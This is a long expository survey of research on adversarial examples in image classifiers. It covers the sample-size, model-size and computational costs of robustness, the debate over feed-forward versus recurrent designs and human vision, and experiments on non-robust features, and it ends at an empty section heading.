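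An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Most of each weight is noise from the single training example, and noise enlarges that sum just as signal does. The shift is about 4,700, which exceeds the signal, so the attack succeeds on about 98% of pictures. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of √10 and the shift falls to about 1,900. The attack then succeeds on fewer than one picture in a thousand.

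Schmidt and colleagues proved that about ε²√d examples are enough, up to a constant factor, for budgets up to 0.25. For very small budgets, one example still suffices. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning method produces a classifier whose expected error under attack is almost one half, about the same as guessing. With so few noisy examples, the best estimate of θ is a faint pattern, with every value smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract it from pictures of one class and add it to pictures of the other. Given only the examples, the two classes then have the same distribution. The same pattern works on every picture and against every learning method, so the model also reproduces the transfer of attacks between classifiers.

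The number of training examples needed grows moderately with image dimension. At the same perturbation budget, training on ImageNet-sized images takes about seven times as many examples as training on CIFAR-10-sized images.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and learns from a single example. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding layer greatly reduced the data that networks needed to classify them robustly. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues also trained on over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where clean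 accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. This is the best sign that their result carries over to photographs, since the theorem covers only a learner that starts with no information about θ.

#### How much data is too much?

Bubeck and colleagues replied that a factor of √d isn't insurmountable. They proved that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited computing time can find a nearly as robust one from a number of examples proportional to log N. When the pictures come from a generator network, that number is roughly the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. They call this "relatively few" examples, which is fair in theory, where the alternative is exponential growth. But it is a lot of labelled photographs, because a generator good enough to produce realistic ones may have hundreds of millions of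 weights.

Two papers from August and September 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, improve the bound on how many examples robust learning needs. The bound depends on the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed in the worst case is proportional to the VC dimension. Both papers prove that the same holds for robust learning, whatever changes the attacker may make. The best previous bound, from 2019, could be exponential in the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning is statistically no harder than ordinary learning when the data can have any distribution.

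This is consistent with the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers on 3,072 values have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so the worst-case theory allows for thousands of examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian task is far easier than the worst case. Ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs a multiple of √d, both well below d. Robust learning therefore needs no more examples than ordinary learning on the hardest data, but it can need many more on data that are easy for an ordinary learner. Photographs may well be such data, since networks classify them accurately with far fewer examples than worst-case theory suggests. The VC dimension of a network grows with its number of weights, so for a network with tens of millions of weights the new guarantee requires many more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains.

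The extra pictures don't need labels, which makes them much cheaper. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into two parts: how often the clean prediction is wrong, and how often an attack can change the prediction. Measuring the second part requires no labels. They found that with enough unlabelled pictures, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and their method improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for Gaussian and two-valued data that extra examples can at first widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers.

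### The cost in size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the network's score to the L2 length of the change in the picture that caused it. If a picture has a score of +1 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, an attacker must change the picture by at least 0.1 to bring the score to zero.

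Suppose n training pictures have d values each, scaled so that a typical picture has length 1, and the labels contain some random noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that any network with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(n × d / p),

up to constants and logarithms. A constant near 1 therefore takes about n × d parameters, whereas merely fitting the labels takes about n.

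The proof uses concentration of measure again, this time to derive a minimum network size rather than an impossibility. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L is fixed before n labels of +1 and −1 are drawn at random. In a concentrated space, a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it can't be near +1 on many pictures and near −1 on many others. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L².

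| Data set | Training pictures (n) | Values per picture (d) | n × d | n × √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 1.7 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 2.8 million |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 193 billion | 497 million |

The numbers in the n × d column are almost certainly too high for real pictures, because pictures don't vary independently in all d directions. A smooth function stays near its average because it averages over many independent directions. If pictures vary in only k directions (k is called the effective dimension), there is less averaging, so the function can vary more and about n × k parameters are enough.

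Nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that for ImageNet it was a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of input values per image. Using all 14 million pictures in the full collection, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time, so they raised the "tantalizing possibility" that the only obstacle to robust models was that networks were too small. But an estimate they cite puts the effective dimension at about 40. For the usual 1,000-class set, that would mean 51 million parameters, fewer than many networks already had. With predictions ranging from 51 million to 193 billion parameters, nobody can tell whether today's networks are large enough.

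Bubeck and Sellke also compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. That is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke chose the range for the dimension themselves and called the comparison "highly speculative". The experiments also measured accuracy on new pictures under L-infinity attacks, while the law concerns training error and L2 changes.

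We can also expect a smaller figure because a Lipschitz constant near 1 protects against much larger changes than the usual budgets allow. It would force an attacker to make a change about as long as the picture itself. If CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a typical picture is about 14 away from the average picture. The L2 budget of 0.5 is 1/28 of that distance, so a Lipschitz constant of 28 would be enough. Dividing 154 million by 28² gives about 200,000 parameters. For changes of length 1.74, the longest that the L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, the figure is about 2.4 million. CIFAR-10 networks often have more parameters than this, so the law doesn't explain why they fail at these budgets.

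#### Noise, tails and other conditions

The law depends on noise in the labels. Without it, a tiny classifier can be both accurate and smooth, like the rule that separates two spheres by comparing an input's length with 1.15. Bubeck and Sellke suggested thinking of the noise as the difficult part of the task, the few percent of pictures that good networks get wrong. They pointed out that stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise avoids the law, and early stopping does help adversarial training in practice. They also showed that compressing a large robust network into a small one does not really avoid it.

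The law also assumes that smooth functions of the data concentrate as tightly as they would for Gaussian data or a mixture of such distributions. Measurements on CIFAR-10 found much less concentration than independent pixels would produce, which is another reason to prefer a lower effective dimension. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (November 2026) weakened this assumption to allow data with heavier tails. The full law still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Networks with n × d parameters far exceed that limit for any ordinary picture size. The guarantee is weaker above the limit, and a Lipschitz constant near 1 then requires only about n × √d parameters, as shown in the last column of the table. Peter constructed data for which the guarantee does weaken, but only for networks vastly larger than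 any in use. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, drops the concentration assumption, which removes the factor of d from the bound that depends on network size.

Other refinements have made the law more general. The original theorem assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves that piecewise-linear two-layer networks obey the law whatever their weights. With m hidden units and n training examples, the Lipschitz constant is at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, so fitting the data smoothly takes roughly one hidden unit per example. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers, whose outputs jump between labels rather than varying smoothly. *Does Order Matter*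 (2026) describes an extension from squared error to the losses commonly used to train classifiers.

These theorems show at most that a network must be large to be robust, not that a large network will be robust. Bubeck and Sellke proved that n × (d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit, but their proof uses a function that stores every training picture and sets the score in a small ball around each one. Its score is zero far from all the stored pictures, so it is useless on new ones. Peter also cites Bombari and colleagues, who found that networks with a random, fixed first layer stayed fragile at every size.

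### The cost in computing

Bubeck and colleagues supported their explanation by constructing a task where a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient, but learning it is still infeasible. Both classes look like Gaussian noise except along a few hidden directions, where the values in one class cluster around certain points and the values in the other cluster around points in between. The clusters are weighted so that the averages of the values, their squares and many of their higher powers exactly match those of a Gaussian.

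Someone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart even after a sizeable change to the input. An exhaustive search could find the directions from about d examples, but it would take exponential time. Gradient descent and most other learning methods learn only from averages over the data, each known to within a small error. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any such algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of d, even if the averages are extremely precise.

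To make the task resemble image classification, they also added an extra value to every example, 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Ordinary training immediately produces a classifier that uses this value and makes no errors. An attacker who can change the value by ρ makes it useless, and the classifier has nothing else to rely on.

The proof does not cover algorithms that inspect individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour search, although the researchers believed these would fail too. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, closed this gap with a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task has a robust classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves. Degwekar (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification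 and Win-Win Results*, proved a kind of converse, that either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier or the task yields new building blocks for cryptography.

#### Is image recognition like this?

These tasks prove that the explanation is possible, but their designers built them to be hard. In every one, an efficient learner can't find the robust pattern, so it can do no better than guess once the attacker has removed the easy clue. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, guessing gets 10% right, and in 2017 adversarial training already got almost half of the attacked pictures right using only gradient descent. At least some robust patterns in photographs are therefore easy to find. The rest could still be hard, since a task may mix both kinds.

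The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained succeeded completely on its training pictures but was less accurate on test pictures. This gap could mean that the network needed more data. It could also mean that no efficient algorithm can learn the general rule, since a large network could still memorise its training set robustly. Training on more pictures with the same methods would distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the gap keeps closing.

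Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn called hardness for natural data the most important open question for their thesis, and noted that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is. Recent positive results identify conditions that make robust learning easy. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for families of classifiers in which few inputs lie near the boundary, at every distance scale. The algorithm learns from ordinary labelled examples, and the share of inputs near the learned classifier's boundary is larger than for the original family by only a constant factor. The hidden-direction tasks show that the existence of a robust classifier isn't enough for efficient learning, so some further condition is needed, but nobody has shown that photographs meet this one.

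### A better method

The remaining possibility is that the training method is at fault. Adversarial training looks for the single network with the lowest worst-case error on the training pictures. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that this can fail with any amount of training data, even for a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1. In ordinary learning, by contrast, choosing the classifier that best fits the training data is close to optimal.

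The 2026 proofs fix the flaw by having many classifiers vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner draws many random sub-samples of the training data, keeping each example with probability one half. It trains a robust classifier on each sub-sample and labels a new picture by majority vote. An individual classifier may have a weak point near almost every picture, but different classifiers have weak points in different places, so an attacker needs one altered picture that fools at least half of them.

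The proof starts from the fact that a classifier trained on a sub-sample withstands every allowed change to the examples in it, provided that perfect robust fitting is possible. If the classifier fails near a training example, that example must have been missing from its sub-sample. Its pattern of failures therefore identifies missing examples, but a family with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns to identify many of them. If each of m examples is held out in turn to test a vote trained on the others, the number of examples on which attacks succeed is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however large m is.

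The vote needs less data but more computation. Montasser proved that some families need a number of training runs exponential in their VC dimension, however much data is available. For feed-forward networks with on-off units, the number grows only polynomially, but that is still far too many runs for a network with millions of parameters. The theorems also assume that each run finds the true minimum of the worst-case training error, which PGD only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose turning the idea into a practical variant of adversarial training. This would help more if real networks failed on different inputs, but adversarial examples transfer easily between networks, which suggests that they often fail on the same ones.

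## The case that feed-forward design is at fault, and the reply that brains are fallible too

Some critics think that more data, weights and computing power won't be enough to make feed-forward networks robust, because the design itself is wrong. Their evidence is how the networks fail when an object is turned, and how the brain is wired.

### The argument from transformations

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested networks on familiar objects in unusual positions. They called the networks' understanding of things like school buses "quite naive", because it covered only a small part of the range of possible poses. Results like this support the following argument:

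1. A system that has learned what a school bus is can recognise one from any angle at which people easily do.
2. Feed-forward networks often fail to recognise a tilted bus, even in full view.
3. They have therefore not learned what a bus is, only which patterns usually accompany the label "school bus" in photographs.
4. Small pixel changes can disturb those patterns without changing the bus, which is why adversarial examples exist.
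5. Adversarial fragility is therefore a symptom of a general defect, and it will last as long as the defect does.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, defends a version of this view and proposes a wider definition of adversarial examples, under which any altered picture counts if it keeps its true label but the classifier gets it wrong. The alteration could be a rotation, a blur or a tiny change to every pixel. The usual norms exclude most such changes. For example, if a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount. In a picture of ImageNet size, that change has an L2 norm of 388, though a person would hardly notice it. Borji wants to make the problem harder so that it rules out more designs.

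The argument is weakest where it moves from the tilted bus to the pixel changes, because networks may fail on the two for different reasons. Few training photographs show a bus on its side, so a network may lack the information it needs to recognize one. But an adversarial picture is almost identical to a photograph that the network labels correctly. Adding more poses to the training set might fix the first problem without helping with the second.

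If a single defect caused both, a treatment for one should also help with the other. But Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reported that adversarially trained networks did particularly badly on rotated and low-contrast pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that some of the most robust classifiers still place category boundaries differently from people. A defender of the single-defect explanation can reply that adversarial training only reduces the fragility, without removing the defect. That may be right, but it would mean that the defect doesn't determine how fragile a network must be.

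#### From "has not learned" to "cannot learn"

Even if all five steps hold, they describe only the networks people have trained so far. The conclusion that nobody can fix the problem also requires the premise that every feed-forward network has the defect, however it is trained.

Experiments alone can't establish that feed-forward design is at fault. As Wichmann and Geirhos point out, a failed network shows only that one design failed with one data set, one objective and one training method, whereas a single success shows that the task is possible. A general claim needs a proof, and such proofs exist for other properties. One shows that networks built from a common type of unit are almost always overconfident on some of their errors. No comparable proof covers tilted buses, and a simple version of the claim is false, because a large enough feed-forward network can approximate any mapping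 from pictures to labels, including the one that people use.

Borji suspects that existing architectures may have no robust solution. Borji argues that convolution, which slides small filters across a picture, favours texture over shape because far more pixels belong to surfaces than to outlines. Borji extends the argument to transformers, a newer design, because they also use a convolution to cut the picture into patches. This is a reasonable explanation of what networks tend to learn, but a filter can detect an edge as easily as a texture, and Wichmann and Geirhos noted that newer networks relied more on shape. The bias therefore makes a robust solution harder to find but does not rule one out.

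The argument also has nothing to do with feedback. Training a network with loops on the same photographs to minimise the same loss would equally reward it for relying on patterns that accompany the label. Errors on tilted buses could equally be evidence of a problem with the photographs or the loss. Critics who blame the feed-forward design in particular need the argument from the brain.

### The argument from the brain

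Neuroscience has encouraged computer vision before. Elsayed and colleagues recall that before anyone had built a working object recogniser, researchers expected it to be possible because brains could do the task. The same reasoning applied to robustness goes like this:

1. People resist the small changes that fool feed-forward networks.
2. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feed-forward ones, and these networks have none.
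3. The feedback is what makes people robust.
4. Feed-forward networks will therefore stay fragile until somebody adds feedback.

Wichmann and Geirhos state the first premise precisely. An attacker can make a standard network label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range. They conjecture that no change of that size would make a person see a crocodile. They admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows, but they think a counterexample is "exceedingly unlikely" because people recognise objects largely by shape and tiny changes can't move an outline much.

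The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the hardest to defend. Brains and networks differ in much more than feedback. Elsayed and colleagues mention that the eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze, responds unevenly to colours, reacts to changes over time and keeps moving around a scene. People also learn from moving, three-dimensional surroundings rather than from a million labelled photographs. With so many differences, comparing people with networks can't show which difference matters.

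#### Hurried and unhurried people

Elsayed and colleagues tried to narrow this down by showing people pictures so briefly that the brain had little time to use feedback. Altered pictures that fooled several networks also misled some of these hurried viewers, but unhurried viewers generally recognised the objects. This fits the idea that feedback protects people. The researchers offered two explanations, however, and only one of them helps the argument:

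- Unhurried people really are more robust, and they owe this to feedback or to connections within the same stage of processing.
- Unhurried people are still highly vulnerable, but to different pictures. Attacks designed on feed-forward networks don't transfer to them because their brains are then working in a different way.

Testing people with an attack designed for a system with feedback would help distinguish these two explanations. The attack should fail against people who have time to look if the first explanation is right, and succeed if the second is. It may also be that a longer look helps because it supplies more evidence. The viewer can move their eyes to several parts of the picture and average out noise, and a feed-forward system could do much the same by classifying several crops and combining the answers.

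The same researchers argued that if the brain resists a class of attacks, then some mechanism can do so, and engineers should look for it. If the brain can be fooled too, they wrote, engineers should perhaps stop trying to make each classifier robust and instead build systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not. For example, a car might check its reading of a road sign against a map.

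#### What feedback might do

The case for feedback also has to explain how feedback would help. Borji, who thinks feedback may be the most critical missing piece, cites a 2020 review by Kreiman and Serre, *Beyond the feedforward sweep*. Feedback and sideways connections in the cortex help with tasks such as separating an object from its background, tracing a contour and grouping the parts that belong together. These tasks all involve the overall layout of a scene, which a tiny perturbation leaves intact.

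Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, describe a more specific possibility called analysis by synthesis. An ordinary classifier gives weight to any pattern that separates the classes in its training data, even if the pattern accounts for almost nothing in the picture. A system that works by synthesis would instead do the following:

1. Make a first guess at what is in the scene.
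2. Use feedback connections to predict the picture that this guess would produce.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual picture.
4. Adjust the guess to reduce the difference, and repeat.

It then chooses the category that best explains the whole picture. An idealised version of this method is guaranteed to resist sufficiently small changes. Suppose the closest cat imitation of a picture is an L2 distance of 6 from it, and the closest dog imitation is 10 away. Changing the picture by a length η alters each distance by at most η, so an attacker needs a change of at least 2, four times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, to make "dog" the better explanation.

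The guarantee requires the search to find the best imitation in each category, and an attacker could try to mislead the search instead. It also requires a generator that can't produce a convincing cat when given the category "dog", because otherwise the two distances would be nearly equal. It would take experiments to find out whether real networks with feedback get any of this benefit.

### Unrolling the loops

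Suppose that feedback does make people robust. It still doesn't follow that a feed-forward network can't be. Consider a small recurrent network, one whose units send signals back to themselves. It receives a picture x through weights W, returns its own activity through weights R, and applies a simple function φ, such as setting negative values to zero. Over three steps its activity h is

h₁ = φ(Wx)

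h₂ = φ(Wx + Rh₁)

h₃ = φ(Wx + Rh₂).

A three-layer feed-forward network can compute h₁ in its first layer, h₂ in its second and h₃ in its third. Each layer has its own connection to the picture, and the second and third use the same weights R. Signals pass through once, without loops, and the output matches the recurrent network's for every possible picture. This method is called unrolling, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, including one with feedback between several stages.

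Because the two networks give every picture the same label, they have the same adversarial examples. So if some recurrent network is robust after 100 steps, some feed-forward network is robust too. Wichmann and Geirhos conclude that a feed-forward network can solve any task that a recurrent network can.

The critics' existence proof therefore undermines their own argument. If a person can label any photograph robustly within a second, and a computer could in principle simulate what the brain does in that second as a long series of small steps, then a robust feed-forward network also exists, though it might be absurdly large.

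#### What survives

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but still think recurrence matters. They point out that feed-forward networks are also a special case of recurrent ones, with the loops removed, and that an unrolled network may not fit in a skull or on the available hardware. This leaves critics of the feed-forward design with three claims.

A recurrent network needs far fewer connections than its feed-forward equivalent. Unrolling one with 10 million connections over 100 steps produces about a billion, and a brain would have to grow every one of them. A computer can store the 10 million weights once and reuse them, but it is then effectively running the recurrent network, and the number of calculations is the same either way. The efficiency advantage is therefore much greater for an animal than for an engineer. In one experiment that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe,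 a recurrent classifier stopped once its confidence was high enough, so it finished quickly on easy pictures and took longer on hard ones. At the same average amount of calculation, it was about as accurate as ordinary feed-forward networks. Its advantage was flexibility, and the experiment tested accuracy on unaltered pictures, not robustness.

Another version of the argument is about learning. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so it has fewer values to learn and might need fewer examples. It might also be more likely to learn a general, reusable procedure, such as joining neighbouring edges into a contour. A feed-forward network could represent the same procedure, but training may never find it. This is the critics' most promising version, because robustness seems to take a lot of data. But it conflicts with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, under which a smooth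 fit to noisy labels requires many adjustable weights, and a shared weight counts only once.

Weight sharing also blurs the line between feed-forward and recurrent networks. Residual networks are a common feed-forward type in which signals can skip layers. They become equivalent to recurrent networks if certain layers have to share their weights, and according to van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, Liao and Poggio found that they then classify about as well as before. Wichmann and Geirhos fooled an ordinary residual network with the bananas, so the depth and wiring that unrolled feedback would provide are evidently not enough for robustness without the right weights.

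The last claim is about unlimited time. A network that keeps running as new images arrive can carry information forward indefinitely, so it has no finite feed-forward equivalent. But if a classifier must label one picture by a deadline, a feed-forward network with enough layers for the longest run can copy it, even if the classifier chooses when to stop. If the system can move and look again, an attacker has to fool it from every angle it might choose. That advantage comes from collecting new pictures, so a feed-forward classifier could have it too.

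So the defensible complaint about feed-forward networks is that ordinary training won't make them robust at a reasonable size and with a reasonable amount of compute, and that training networks with feedback connections would. This may be true, but we can't establish it from the wiring of the cortex.

### The reply that brains are fallible too

Everything in the argument from the brain assumes that people are robust. The opposing view denies this. At its strongest, it runs as follows:

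1. Every perceptual system makes errors, and for almost any picture there is a small change that leads to one.
2. Finding that change is practically impossible without gradients or a very large number of queries.
3. Nobody has the gradients of a brain, and no person will answer millions of questions about nearly identical pictures.
4. We would therefore know of no adversarial examples for people even if there were a great many.

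The linear explanation of adversarial examples shows how strong the second premise is. In a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs and weights of equal size, a random pattern has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of shifting the score even a tenth as far as the attacker's best pattern. Someone could therefore spend a lifetime showing a volunteer randomly altered pictures of bananas and learn nothing about the worst case.

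A human volunteer's gradients can be estimated by changing one input at a time and recording the response, but a single estimate would take 150,528 trials, or about 42 hours at one per second. The volunteer would also have to report an exact, noise-free score on each trial, whereas a real person would give the same label, such as "banana", every time.

Visual illusions are a poorer argument for human fallibility. Borji replies that people are still far more robust than networks, that illusions exploit many different functions of the brain, and that they affect a tiny part of what we see. Wichmann and Geirhos add that each illusion depends on a particular arrangement, whereas an attacker can start from any photograph. Borji also argues that illusions take great skill to make, while one step along the gradient is enough to fool a network. But this difference doesn't help decide between the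 two views, because artists who design illusions have no gradient to follow, and illusions might be easy to make if they had one.

The best support for the idea that brains have hidden vulnerabilities comes from Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They fitted a network to the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of its pathway for recognising objects, and used the network's gradients to design small changes to pictures. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses and tried again the next day. The attacks grew stronger as the model improved. The model was never perfect, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound on what an attacker with the neurons' real gradients could achieve. The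 researchers think neuroscientists had underestimated this sensitivity for years by relying on changes that weren't aimed at a particular neuron.

Finding a sensitive neuron does not show that the monkey would make a mistake, though. The animal's decision depends on many neurons, and a change tuned to one of them may have little effect on the rest. The monkey also saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, which again leaves little time for feedback.

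#### How near is nearby?

The weakest premise in the reply is that an error lies close to almost every picture. This is trivially true if the attacker can change a picture enough to replace the bananas with a crocodile. The reply shows that brains are no better than ordinary networks only if errors are about as close for brains as for networks. High-dimensional geometry doesn't guarantee that, because natural images seem to be much less concentrated than the theorems require. Experience with networks doesn't guarantee it either, because although attackers have succeeded against practically every network whose gradients they had, some networks force them to make much larger changes than others, and a brain could require even larger ones.

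Attacks that transfer between networks also provide some evidence, because they rarely fool people who have time to look. If people shared the networks' weaknesses, these attacks should fool them too. Any hidden weaknesses in people must therefore be mostly different, as in Elsayed and colleagues' second explanation.

However, relying on shape may not protect people from adversarial examples. People usually recognise things by shape, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. Wichmann and Geirhos themselves note that researchers once widely believed that networks recognised objects by shape, until experiments designed to test this showed otherwise.

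The lack of known adversarial examples for people is thus weak evidence in either direction. A search that used a good model of human vision would give stronger evidence. Wichmann and Geirhos say they would be convinced if a person looked straight at the altered photograph of bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel value changed by more than 1% of its range, and chose "crocodile" over "banana". Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that human judgement can't supply the correct label for a picture that fools everyone. Fixing the original photograph and the size of the change in advance helps with this problem. If brains are as vulnerable as ordinary networks, attacks should approach Wichmann and Geirhos's standard as models of the visual system improve, but if people are robust, attacks should stop improving well short of it, however accurate the models become.

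## What ordinarily trained networks respond to

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, but they rarely fool people who have time to look. This suggests that networks share sensitivities that people lack. These sensitivities could come from the training photographs, the way networks learn from them, or the architecture, and each source would need a different remedy.

### Accuracy from many weak clues

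Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which the data alone make every accurate classifier fragile. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 numbers. The first number equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean η × y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

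If d is 3,072 and η is 3/√d, or about 0.054, a single weak number has the same sign as the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, so it predicts the label much better than the first number does.

An attacker who can change each number by 2η, about 0.11, can move every weak number's mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. A change of this size hardly affects the first number, which is always close to 1 or −1.

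Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. In 5% of natural examples, the first number is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the first number in at most a fifth of these cases, because each time it does, it makes an error. The attack makes the other 95% of examples look exactly like these, except that the first number is now right. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, correct under attack. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the first number gets 95% with or without an attack. For linear classifiers, ordinary training on unlimited data leads to over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training leads to the classifier that uses only the first number.

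The model explains well why ordinary training picks up fragile patterns, since any pattern that correlates with the label lowers the loss. It is weaker evidence that robust image classifiers must be less accurate. The trade-off is unavoidable in the model because the attack turns a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other. Photographs of different classes, however, seem to differ by much more than the usual attack budgets allow. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), which reran the model with 100 weak numbers, mentions similar doubts about whether it reflects real data.

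Tsipras and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more. They suggested that networks outscore people on some benchmarks because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, a network that stops using these patterns will lose some accuracy, even if a better classifier would not need them.

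### Training on the perturbations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. It defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. For a picture x with label y, either +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful on natural pictures, but an attacker can reverse its relationship to the label.

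Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Use an ordinary network's gradients to find a small change that makes the network answer "cat".
3. Save the altered picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

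In one version, each picture's new class was random. In the other, it followed a fixed rule, with every dog assigned to the class "cat", for example. A network that learned the visible shapes under the fixed rule would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
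| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The new networks had learned something true about dogs and cats from changes that people can barely see. So at least some adversarial perturbations contain real evidence about the class they push a network towards, and a network can learn from it even when everything a person would notice points to the wrong answer.

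An alternative explanation is that the attack may also slightly alter robust features, so that they give some evidence for the label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind in the random version. The fixed-rule version is harder to explain this way because its robust features point to the wrong class.

The experiment also helps to explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures. The better an architecture then did on the real test set, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled an ordinarily trained network with that architecture. Networks trained on similar photographs seem to learn the same brittle patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools all of them.

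#### Can robustness be put into the data?

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the non-robust features. They fed each training picture to a robustified network and recorded the values in its last layer before the class scores. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the network produced nearly the same values, and gave the result the training picture's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new pictures was partly robust, although its training included no attacks. When they used an ordinarily trained network to make the pictures instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

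They concluded that the vulnerability is partly a property of the data set and doesn't depend on the standard training method. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which the improvement was limited. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on robustified pictures had 42.2% accuracy under an attack of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At the usual budget of 8/255, the first network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

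Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features had come back. When they used the new network to make a second generation of pictures, these looked like pictures made with an ordinary network. They suggest that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust parts without learning the robust feature they form. A data set can therefore make non-robust features available, but which ones a network uses also depends on how it processes and learns from the pictures.

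### A second kind of adversarial example

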